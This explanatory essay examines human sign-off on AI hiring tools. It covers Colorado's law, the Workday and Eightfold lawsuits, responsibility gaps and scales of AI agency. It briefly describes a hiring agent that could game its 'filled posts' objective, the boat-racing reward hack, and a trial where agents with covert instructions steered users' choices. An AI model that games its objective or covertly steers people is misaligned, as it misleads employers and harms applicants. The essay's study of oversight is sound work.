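Colorado can't enforce any of this yet. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the federal court to suspend the deadlines in the case. The court then issued an order on 27 April 2026. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes the order, which also provides for replacement legislation. xAI has 28 days after the rules are finally adopted to ask for a preliminary injunction, and the state can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

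If the 28 days began on 19 November, xAI has until 17 December. They may begin later, because Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules had been adopted but weren't yet final. Either way, the act will almost certainly take effect on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order also protects companies from penalties and investigation for alleged violations up to the end of the 14 days. If that protection carries over to the new act, an employer that violates the act in January won't be investigated or penalized for it later.

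Only the attorney general can enforce the act. If a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before the state can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Applicants can't sue under the act, but they keep their existing rights under discrimination law. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act, assuming the work would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time position.

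So New York City's problem could return in a milder form. An employer initially decides for itself whether it can rebut the presumption. If it concludes that it can, it sends no notices or explanations, and rejected applicants don't learn that there was a tool they could complain about. In Colorado, the employer at least needs records to support its conclusion, although these will matter only if somebody asks to see them. An employer in New York could rely on a loose claim that its recruiters had discretion.

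### Applying the tests to 1,000 applicants

The recruiter in the earlier example has 1,000 applicants and a tool that proposes interviewing the top 50. She could read every file, at three minutes each, before confirming the list, or she could read only the top 50 and confirm the 950 rejections without reading those files. In both cases, she can see all the scores, has the training and authority to change any result, and works for an employer large enough for California's privacy regulations to apply.

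The first version takes 50 hours and the second takes two and a half. Colorado's act doesn't forbid the second, but it requires the employer to tell the 950 people about the tool and to offer them a review to the extent commercially reasonable. If 20 of them asked for a review and each took half an hour, the employer would spend 10 hours, far less than the 47.5 hours it saved by not reading the files. Software can send most of the notices. Many employers may therefore find it less work to accept that their tool is covered than to make the original sign-off real.

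For comparison, the table begins with British law, which treats a decision as solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it. The first row applies this test as the ICO did to the hiring manager who only glanced at the red candidates.

| Test | She reads all 1,000 files | She reads only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: meaningful human involvement | The decisions are human ones, as long as she really considers each result | The 950 rejections are solely automated decisions |
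| California: human involvement | The tool is outside the privacy regulations | The regulations cover the 950 rejections. Applicants get notice and can ask for information, but may have no right to opt out or appeal |
| Colorado: material influence | The state presumes that the scores mattered, but the employer can probably rebut this with records of her review | The employer has almost nothing with which to rebut the presumption for the 950. They get an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human review, where commercially reasonable |

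## Who is answerable when a person has approved the AI's choice?

Suppose the recruiter confirms the list of 50, and a year later her employer discovers that the tool scored applicants over 40 too low. Her name is in the log beside all 950 rejections, so she appears to have made the decisions. But she had less power over the error rate than the vendor, which built the model, or the employer, which chose it and gave her 100 minutes to review 1,000 applications.

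### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they could barely control, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

Elish developed the idea by studying accidents. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they wrongly inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspaper headlines blamed human error.

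In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless suspected that Uber wasn't at fault, and wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

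These operators were partly at fault. The safety driver, for instance, was looking down just before the crash. But Elish objects that people blame operators out of proportion to their control. She also describes something very close to a hiring sign-off. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on an automated lane change by clicking the turn signal, and Elon Musk stressed that drivers couldn't yet "abdicate responsibility".

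Blame doesn't always fall on the operator, though. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The operators couldn't have known about the error, and investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the overdoses. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident.

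A biased hiring tool doesn't cause a crash, so the public will probably never hear of the recruiter. She is more likely to take the blame inside the company, where a manager might find her name in the log, tell her to be more careful, and keep the tool. Elish didn't study this situation, and she wrote about how people assign blame, not about legal liability.

### The responsibility gap

Another worry is that nobody will be to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people can't be responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can't predict. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility. Everyone in the hiring example seems to have an excuse, since the recruiter didn't know about the bias, the employer trusted the vendor, and the vendor's engineers never intended the bias.

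*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that lack of control is not always an excuse. It gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car at that moment, but he is still responsible because he chose to drive despite knowing the risk. By the same reasoning, someone who deploys an autonomous system is responsible for the kinds of harm they could foresee, even if they can't predict each mistake. A gap in responsibility remains only if another condition for responsibility is missing, for example because nobody could have foreseen the harm.

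This is a good answer for hiring, because biased screening is a well-known risk. But the chapter treats the user of the technology as the most obvious person to hold responsible, and in hiring it isn't clear who the user is. The recruiter uses the tool because her employer tells her to. The executive who bought the tool and decided how much time to allow for review is most like the driver who chose to get into the car.

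Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies created responsibility gaps long before AI did. They also argue that blame is only one kind of responsibility that can be lacking. Someone may be unable to explain a decision that AI helped them make, or a public body may be unable to explain itself to citizens. The people who build and use a system may also fail to see that preventing harm is part of their job.

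A sign-off can give people someone to blame without fixing any of these other problems. If the recruiter sees only a score of 0.31, she can't tell an applicant why he was unsuitable. Her sign-off might even make people less careful, if the engineers assume that she will catch the tool's mistakes and she assumes that they have already tested it.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that such policies can do harm. His argument runs roughly as follows:

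1. The policies allow agencies to use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them.
2. This protects the public only if that person can notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. The evidence suggests that people usually can't do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore leave many of the mistakes in place.
5. They also make the algorithms seem safe, and let agencies and vendors blame the overseer when something goes wrong.
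6. The policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them.

In hiring experiments, reviewers often followed biased or mistaken advice, which supports the claim that people oversee algorithms badly. But their working conditions may be part of the reason. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. An employer could give its recruiters more time. Radiologists working with AI also did well in the Swedish breast screening trial. So the evidence shows that rushed oversight often fails, but not that people can't oversee algorithms.

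The claim that oversight policies legitimise bad tools is harder to test, because nobody knows how many organisations would have bought the tools without a promise of human review. The claim is plausible in hiring, where employers often reassure applicants that people make the final decisions.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight they plan to rely on. The public would then review their justification and approve or reject it.

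Public approval is hard to adapt to private employers, which have no electorate. But an employer could test whether a tool's scores predict performance at work, compare its rejection rates for different groups, and check whether its recruiters catch planted mistakes. American discrimination law already requires some of this justification, but usually only after an applicant has sued and shown that the tool disadvantages a protected group. Green's approach would require it before the tool rejected anyone.

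### What a reviewer can add

One reply to Green is that a reviewer can be useful even if error rates barely change. Suppose the recruiter corrects only two of the 950 rejections. Accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points, but two people get interviews they deserved. If her notes show that both had military careers, the employer also learns something about where the tool fails. Applicants also have someone to ask about a decision, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think being able to ask for reasons matters even when nobody is looking for someone to blame.

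This is a good argument for having a responsible person, but a weaker one for making her approve every decision. Someone who handles appeals could also answer questions, keep records and correct mistakes in far less time than it takes to read every rejected application.

Approval in advance can help applicants who would never think to appeal, and it can do so before other people have filled the interview places. But if the recruiter doesn't read the applications, her approvals could later be mistaken for evidence that she had assessed them carefully.

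### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main American lawsuit on AI screening is about whether a software vendor can be liable for rejecting job applicants. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using Workday's software and been rejected every time. Workday denies his allegations.

Judge Rita Lin set out the plaintiff's claims against Workday in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim, so her account of the facts is not a finding that Workday discriminated.

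Mobley alleges that he was qualified for the jobs, including one at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Lin found it plausible that software had made such decisions automatically. The timing doesn't show what kind of software it was, though, since a fixed rule could produce a rejection as quickly as an AI score could.

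Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. Workday argued that the federal discrimination laws didn't cover it because it only sold software. But those laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants.

She distinguished this from ordinary software. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

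Lin also described a case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does this. The employers wouldn't have intended to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap, and Lin thought Congress had closed it by including agents in the law.

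Her ruling of July 2024 let only some of Mobley's claims continue:

| Claim | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday acted as the employers' agent | Allowed | Employers had allegedly delegated the screening of applicants to it |
| Its tools disproportionately rejected people by race, age or disability | Allowed | The number and timing of the rejections, along with alleged bias in the training data, made this plausible |
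| Workday was an employment agency | Dismissed | It screened applicants but didn't find them for employers |
| Workday discriminated intentionally | Dismissed | Knowing about a discriminatory effect isn't the same as intending it |
| Workday helped employers break California law | Dismissed, but Mobley could try again | He hadn't identified any employer that discriminated |

Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, an entry in a database of civil rights lawsuits, reports that Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for a collective action, which allows other people to join Mobley's age discrimination claim. She later extended it to applicants whom employers had assessed with the AI features of HiredScore, a company that Workday had acquired. In December 2025, she approved a plan for notifying possible members.

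The case against Workday grew again in 2026. The judge called it "odd" for Workday, a Californian company, to claim that California's civil rights laws didn't apply, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In June, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that she had refused to dismiss the claims before her. These included disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). The case was still unresolved in August, when The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) said it could have far-reaching consequences.

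The age claim faces a particular risk on appeal. Lin held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, challenge practices because of their effects, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held the opposite.

If recruiters at the employers really reviewed Mobley's applications and approved his rejections, Workday could argue that the employers hadn't delegated the decisions. A sign-off might therefore protect the vendor more than the employer. But it might not protect the vendor either, because Lin counted both recommending and rejecting applicants as part of a traditional hiring function.

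### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued another hiring software company, Eightfold AI, in a California state court in January 2026. They claim that its tool's scores are consumer reports, which would give applicants some of the rights people have when an employer runs a background check. This claim doesn't require them to prove that the tool discriminates.

Their complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from sources outside their applications, including social media, and scores their likelihood of success from 0 to 5. It also alleges that employers often discard low scorers before a person looks at them. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses only data that applicants choose to share or that its customers provide.

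Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the consumer reports that agencies supply to help employers make hiring decisions can cover an applicant's character or personal characteristics as well as credit. The employer must tell the applicant about the report and get permission before obtaining it. Before rejecting the applicant based even partly on the report, the employer must provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights, including the right to dispute errors.

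A human sign-off would make little difference under this theory. If the recruiter relied on the score at all, the employer would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them, however carefully she had read the application. Applicants could then correct a wrong job title or a missing qualification while they could still get the job.

The weak point in the case is whether Eightfold counts as a reporting agency. It looks like one if it assembles information about people from many sources and sells assessments of them, but more like an ordinary software supplier if it only processes applications an employer has already received. The dispute about where Eightfold gets its data is therefore central. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance in 2024 that supported treating some hiring scores as consumer reports, but withdrew it in May 2025.

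### How far approval protects an employer

Discrimination law has no general exemption for decisions that a person approved. Under state rules such as Colorado's, the duties an employer owes its applicants depend on human review, but an employer can meet those duties and still lose a discrimination case.

The most relevant theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended that. Under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win if the employer refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative that discriminates less. A recruiter's signature isn't evidence that a score predicts performance at work, so it doesn't help the employer make this defence.

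An employer also can't always rely on people to repair a tool's results later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees were less likely than white employees to pass a written test for promotion. The state then chose among those who passed in a way that gave Black candidates a higher promotion rate overall. The Supreme Court held that this didn't excuse the test, because the law also protected the individuals the test had excluded. An employer whose tool rejects most applicants before a recruiter sees them could have the same problem, even if the recruiter's final choices are balanced.

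If the recruiter reads every application and often departs from the tool's scores, her review can also help the employer, because applicants will find it harder to prove that the tool caused their rejections. They can still challenge her own decisions, because the Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that disparate impact analysis also applies to subjective judgements.

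When applicants allege intentional discrimination, the employer can argue that the recruiter didn't know about the tool's bias. But courts sometimes consider the motives of people who influenced the final decision-maker. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a hospital executive dismissed a technician after reviewing his file and relying on accusations from supervisors who were hostile to his military service. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable for the supervisors' hostility even though the executive didn't share it. A hiring tool has no motives, so the case doesn't apply directly, but it shows that an unbiased person's approval of a biased recommendation doesn't always protect the employer from liability.

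The recruiter is usually protected from these federal claims. Lin's order cites an earlier appeals court ruling that individual supervisors aren't personally liable under Title VII or the age discrimination law. The appeals court reasoned that an employer that has to pay damages will soon correct the employee responsible. The law therefore places liability on the organisation, which can change the tool, but the organisation can still blame the recruiter internally.

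### Federal policy on disparate impact

Applicants now get much less help from the federal government with disparate impact claims. In April 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, asked to file a brief supporting Mobley. A year later, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order's main argument is that the threat of liability pushes employers to consider race so that their results look balanced.

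In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close the disparate impact complaints it was still investigating. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its own disparate impact rules. The two departments' changes do not directly govern private hiring, but they follow the same policy.

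The executive order couldn't repeal Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. Applicants can therefore still sue, as Mobley has, and states can enforce their own laws. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes an "increasingly complex compliance landscape" for employers there.

But the loss of federal investigations matters especially for AI screening, because a rejected applicant can't see how the tool scored the other applicants. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues. Without its help, an applicant has to find a lawyer and persuade a judge that discrimination is plausible before the employer or vendor has to hand over the data that could prove it.

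## When does delegating to an AI system give it more agency?

Judge Lin let the case against Workday go ahead partly because Workday's tools, unlike a spreadsheet, allegedly take part in deciding whom to hire. AI researchers draw a similar distinction when they talk about a system's agency. Many treat agency as a matter of degree, and a system can have some without being conscious or morally responsible.

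If the recruiter with 1,000 applicants stops approving the tool's list and lets the tool send the rejections itself, the tool presumably gains some agency. How much it gains is less clear, and it may already have had most of that agency while she was still clicking "confirm".

### What raises a system's agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, don't draw a line between systems that have agency and systems that lack it. They list four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

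- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person mediating or intervening.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

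Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write up the results, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. The idea draws partly on principal-agent theory in economics, in which a principal delegates a task without spelling out how to do it, to an agent who has different information and incentives. An employer that hires a recruitment agency is a principal in this sense.

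Removing human sign-off increases a system's directness of impact but doesn't change the other three characteristics, because the model, the instructions and the objective stay the same. Whether this adds much agency therefore depends on the kind of system.

Chan and colleagues hold that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency. The robots are autonomous in the sense that they run for long periods without an operator, but they work strictly within the factory, and their actions affect only the intended outcome, the product. This kind of autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, so a robot can be highly autonomous while following a fixed program.

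If agency comes in degrees and directness raises it, it is a little awkward to say that the robots have none at all. The claim makes more sense if the characteristics multiply rather than add up. Chan and colleagues give no formula, but suppose we score underspecification and directness from 0 to 1, multiply the scores, and ignore the other two characteristics. If removing a sign-off raises directness from 0.2 to 1, agency doesn't change for a fixed rule with an underspecification of 0, but it rises by 0.4 for a ranking tool that scores 0.5 and by 0.72 for an agent that scores 0.9. The numbers are invented, but on this reading an approval step matters much more for a system that works out its own methods.

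### Four hiring systems

The account is easier to judge when applied to particular systems. The ratings below are rough, and one depends on what "directness" means, which is disputed.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule rejects applicants without a licence, with no reviewer | None | High | Very low | None |
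| A language model ranks applicants and a recruiter clicks through | Medium | Disputed | Medium | Low |
| The same model ranks them, but a reviewer reads each file first | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| An AI agent has instructions to fill the post | High | High | High | High |

The licence rule resembles the factory robot because the employer has specified everything it does. But its effects aren't confined to a factory, and they can go beyond the intended outcome. If the form asks for a British forklift licence, an applicant with an equally good foreign one will truthfully answer no, and the rule will reject someone the employer would have wanted. I would still rate its agency close to zero, because the mistake lies in the employer's question, and Chan and colleagues treat agency as distinct from mistakes and bugs. A rule with almost no agency can still do a lot of harm by wrongly rejecting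 many people.

The language model has more room to choose. The recruiter gives it the advert and 1,000 CVs and asks for the best 50, but nobody tells it how to weigh a career break against a degree. The task's underspecification is only medium because its form is fixed.

A hiring system's goal-directedness is harder to rate. A model trained on past hiring decisions to predict who will get an offer has a measurable objective. A general language model has no measurable objective for hiring, although its rankings may look like an attempt to match CVs to the job advert.

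Because the definition of long-term planning includes predictions over a long period, a tool that predicts whether applicants will stay for two years would score higher than one that predicts whether they will pass next week's interview. Neither tool plans anything, so I wouldn't count the longer prediction as much of an increase in agency.

Having a reviewer read each file first doesn't change the software, so it can only affect directness. I rate directness low rather than zero because reading the file doesn't remove the tool's influence on the reviewer. Ben, the invented recruiter who followed the tool on his 60 hard cases, might have read all of those files first.

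The agent scores high on every measure. If the employer tells it to fill a warehouse manager's post by the end of March, it has to choose where to search, whom to write to, what to ask candidates and when to reject them. These choices depend on one another, since an agent that writes only to people at two rival firms in the first week may have only those people to interview in the third.

The combination also matters because it gives an agent freedom to meet its goal through a shortcut. Chan and colleagues describe an AI system that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by circling forever instead of finishing the course. A hiring agent scored on filled posts could similarly favour people likely to accept quickly over people who would do the job well. A fixed rule cannot find such a shortcut, and a ranking tool has much less freedom to do so than an agent.

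The agent's directness is high even if the manager still has to sign the contract, because that signature covers only the person hired. The agent has already rejected every other applicant without anyone's approval.

### Did the agency rise before the sign-off went?

People disagree about how much agency an AI tool has when it ranks candidates and a recruiter approves the ranking with little scrutiny. On what I'll call the formal view, the tool gains agency when the employer removes the approval step. On the functional view, it had already gained agency when the recruiter's approvals stopped changing outcomes.

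*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems for running computer services, takes a view close to the formal one, grading a system's authority by the strongest action the system takes without a new human decision. An AI investigator that chooses its own diagnostic queries becomes more capable but gains no authority to change the service. If a click counts as a human decision, the ranking tool has no authority to reject anyone either.

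The best argument for the formal view is that even a neglected approval step limits what can happen. Suppose a faulty update gives every applicant the same score, and the tool proposes the first 50 in alphabetical order. A recruiter who has clicked through every list for a year might still notice that all the surnames begin with A or B. If the tool sends its own emails, the other 950 applicants could receive rejections before she gets to work. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences.

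The formal view also avoids making a tool's agency depend on how tired somebody is. On the functional view, the same software could have more agency on a busy Friday than on a quiet Monday, which sounds strange. I don't find this a strong objection, though, because directness of impact depends on what the people around the software do as well as on the software itself.

In support of the functional view, suppose the tool wrongly rejects 30 of the 950 applicants, and the recruiter confirms the list without opening a file. If her employer then removes the confirm button, the same 30 people are still rejected, a few seconds sooner. The tool's effect on applicants is otherwise the same, so it is hard to see how removing the button could have given it more agency.

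Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people only as a rubber stamp. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if human approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than under the policy. People who keep the right to choose can also lose influence over the outcome. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour a particular option, and the people they were helping chose that option 86% of the time. Some of those people would presumably have chosen it anyway, so 86% overstates the agents' influence.

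However, the functional view should account for what would happen to a bad recommendation. A careful reviewer might read 1,000 files and rightly approve every recommendation. The tool hasn't gained agency from this, because she would have rejected a bad one.

A reviewer's influence also depends on which options she sees. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that whoever controls which options are presented can shape a decision without having the final say. If an AI system shows a recruiter only 50 of 1,000 applicants, she controls only part of the decision, even if she can freely reject any of the 50.

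Chan and colleagues' wording is compatible with both views. They define directness as acting without "mediation or intervention by a human", meaning with no human in the loop. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" is in the loop and arguably mediates, but she hardly intervenes. Their purpose fits the functional view better, because they want people to recognise when they are giving up agency to AI systems. If recruiters click "confirm" without checking anything, they have already given up most of that agency before their employer removes the button.

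I think the functional view is right about ordinary cases. If the recruiter would have stopped 90% of the wrong rejections, removing her makes the tool's impact much more direct, but if she would have stopped only 2%, it makes little difference to most applicants. The formal view is right, though, that removing her also takes away a chance to catch a gross failure, which may be worth keeping even if she almost never uses it.

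### What each view implies for policy

Under the formal view, it would make sense to regulate what a tool is permitted to do. A regulator could require an audit before any tool may reject applicants without human sign-off, and an inspector could check compliance in the software's settings. These checks would be easy to carry out, but an employer could easily avoid the audit by having someone press a button to confirm each rejection.

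Chan and colleagues suggest banning AI systems above some threshold of agency from consequential sectors such as finance, health care and criminal justice. If such a rule covered hiring and took the formal view, it might allow a ranking that a person approves with a click but ban the same ranking without the click.

The functional view suggests that regulation should depend on evidence of what reviewers do. Britain's data protection regulator already does something like this when it treats rubber-stamped rejections as solely automated decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles* lists evidence that a firm could collect, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them the proposal's consequences. Like *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, it also recommends planting mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them.

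Testing whether reviewers stop bad recommendations costs money, and the results can go out of date when the workload rises. A vendor also couldn't say in advance which rules its tool would fall under, because that would depend on how busy each customer's recruiters were. A regulator could solve some of these problems by treating a tool as if it acted alone unless the employer had recent evidence that its reviewers stopped bad recommendations. Small employers would then probably accept the stricter rules rather than collect the evidence.

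### Scales of automation and autonomy

Engineers graded delegation to computers long before they worried about AI agents. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at levels 2 to 4 it offers options, from a complete set down to a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in how much information it gives the person.

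A sign-off is therefore level 5, and a veto period is only one step higher.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This is useful in hiring because an employer can require approval for the final choice while AI summarises the interviews without review, and a single number for the whole process would hide that difference.

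*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each named after the user's role: operator (level 1), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer (level 5). The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action, and an observer can only watch the agent and switch it off.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user, and separates it from capability and agency. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention, in a loose sense, and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. A developer can also give a very capable agent low autonomy by making it ask before every step.

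In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI systems separately on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They rate Waymo's self-driving car higher on autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools, but lower on generality. So it may not be possible to say which of two systems has more agency overall.

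The table applies the scales to the four hiring systems. The placements are approximate, because none of these scales was made for hiring.

| System | Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence rule, no reviewer | 7 or higher | 5 | 1 |
| Ranking, recruiter clicks through | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ranking, reviewer reads each file | 5 | 4 | 1 |
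| Agent told to fill the post | 7 or higher | 4 or 5 | 4 |

The first two scales rank the licence rule about as high as the agent, since neither the rule nor the agent waits for a person. That makes sense for scales of delegation, but it means they don't measure agency in Chan and colleagues' sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale also depends on how many tasks a system can do independently, so a rule that does only one ranks low.

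None of the three distinguishes a recruiter who clicks through from one who reads each file, so in practice they all take the formal view. Feng and colleagues do list rubber-stamping as an open question for level 4, and they note that a level 4 agent has similar risks to a level 5 agent if a user can let it achieve something with a simple approval.

Their proposed test wouldn't solve this. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help from a user. If it falls short of a target, the user gives approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice, and so on, until the agent reaches the target. The agent's level depends on the least involvement it needed to get there. The test would reveal an agent that needs more help than its developer claims. But an agent that only needs someone to press "approve" would get level 4 whether or not real users read what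 they approve.

The problem matters more once organisations attach rules to the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses Feng and colleagues' levels to help classify the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. A company could then reduce its obligations by calling a recruiter an approver, even if she approves everything.

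Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale accounts for people between a system and the world. They call an environment "mediated" if the system can affect the real world only through people. For each degree of impact above observation, efficacy is one level lower in a mediated environment than in a physical one. This seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, which is all they claim it to be, but the reduction is the same whether the reviewer is attentive or inattentive. Automatic rejection emails also fit the scale poorly. They reach applicants without a human intermediary, so the environment isn't mediated, but it doesn't seem physical either, because the definition of a physical environment involves tangible objects.

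Even the names of levels can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including an earlier one by Morris and colleagues in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning the AI helps only when a person asks. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the AI does most of the planning and the work. An employer offered a "consultant-level" system should ask the vendor whether the consultant is the AI or the user.

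### Does talk of AI agency hide human choices?

Some critics would rather not talk about AI agency at all. An employer that tells an applicant "the system rejected you" leaves out the people who bought the system, set the cut-off and decided that nobody would read the file. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call this kind of move "agency laundering", in which someone uses a technology to obscure their own moral responsibility and so keeps others from demanding an account. An article on AIhub similarly argues that mistaking a system's functional independence for moral agency makes it easier to deflect responsibility.

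Chan and colleagues accept most of this, and agree that describing AI systems as if they were people can hide the human work and decisions behind them. But they reject the conclusion that AI agency is a myth. In their sense of the word, attributing agency to a system doesn't shift responsibility onto it, just as an employee's agency doesn't stop the employer from being liable for negligent hiring when the employee causes harm. They also think it is wrong to assume that developers fully control what their systems do. They argue that people who rule out AI agency in advance won't notice when they are handing over their own agency to an AI system.

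I think this reply works as long as people use the four characteristics and don't just say that a system "has agency". In the case of the hiring agent, someone chose to leave the method open, someone let it send rejections, someone made a filled post the measure of success, and someone gave it weeks to work without supervision. An applicant or a court can ask who made each of these choices. (Not every characteristic comes from a deliberate choice. Chan and colleagues warn that agency may also emerge as models become more capable in general, though a person still has to decide to use them.)

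The objection also applies to sign-offs, where talk of human agency can mislead people. An employer that says "a recruiter approved every rejection" obscures its own part in the outcome if it gave her six seconds per file.

### When the person who delegates gains agency

Delegation also changes the recruiter's own agency. With an agent that searches, writes and interviews, she might fill five posts in the time she used to spend on one, so she can bring about more of what she wants. But she chooses less of what happens, because the agent settles hundreds of small questions that she used to settle herself, such as whether a candidate's vague answer deserved a follow-up.

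Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. He blames Sheridan and Verplank's scale for spreading the idea that it must, and puts the two on separate axes. A surgical robot, for example, can be highly automated and still let a surgeon make more precise cuts. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where more automation did leave pilots with less control, because the manual didn't mention its automated flight control system and Boeing hadn't trained them to override it.

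An employer could apply Shneiderman's idea to hiring. The recruiter might change the weight given to experience, see at once who enters and leaves the top 50, and open any file to find out why. She would have more control over the shortlist than if she had skimmed 1,000 CVs herself. But while surgeons can see where they are cutting, the recruiter cannot see whether the applicants the tool rejected would have been good at the job, so she may feel much more in control than she is.

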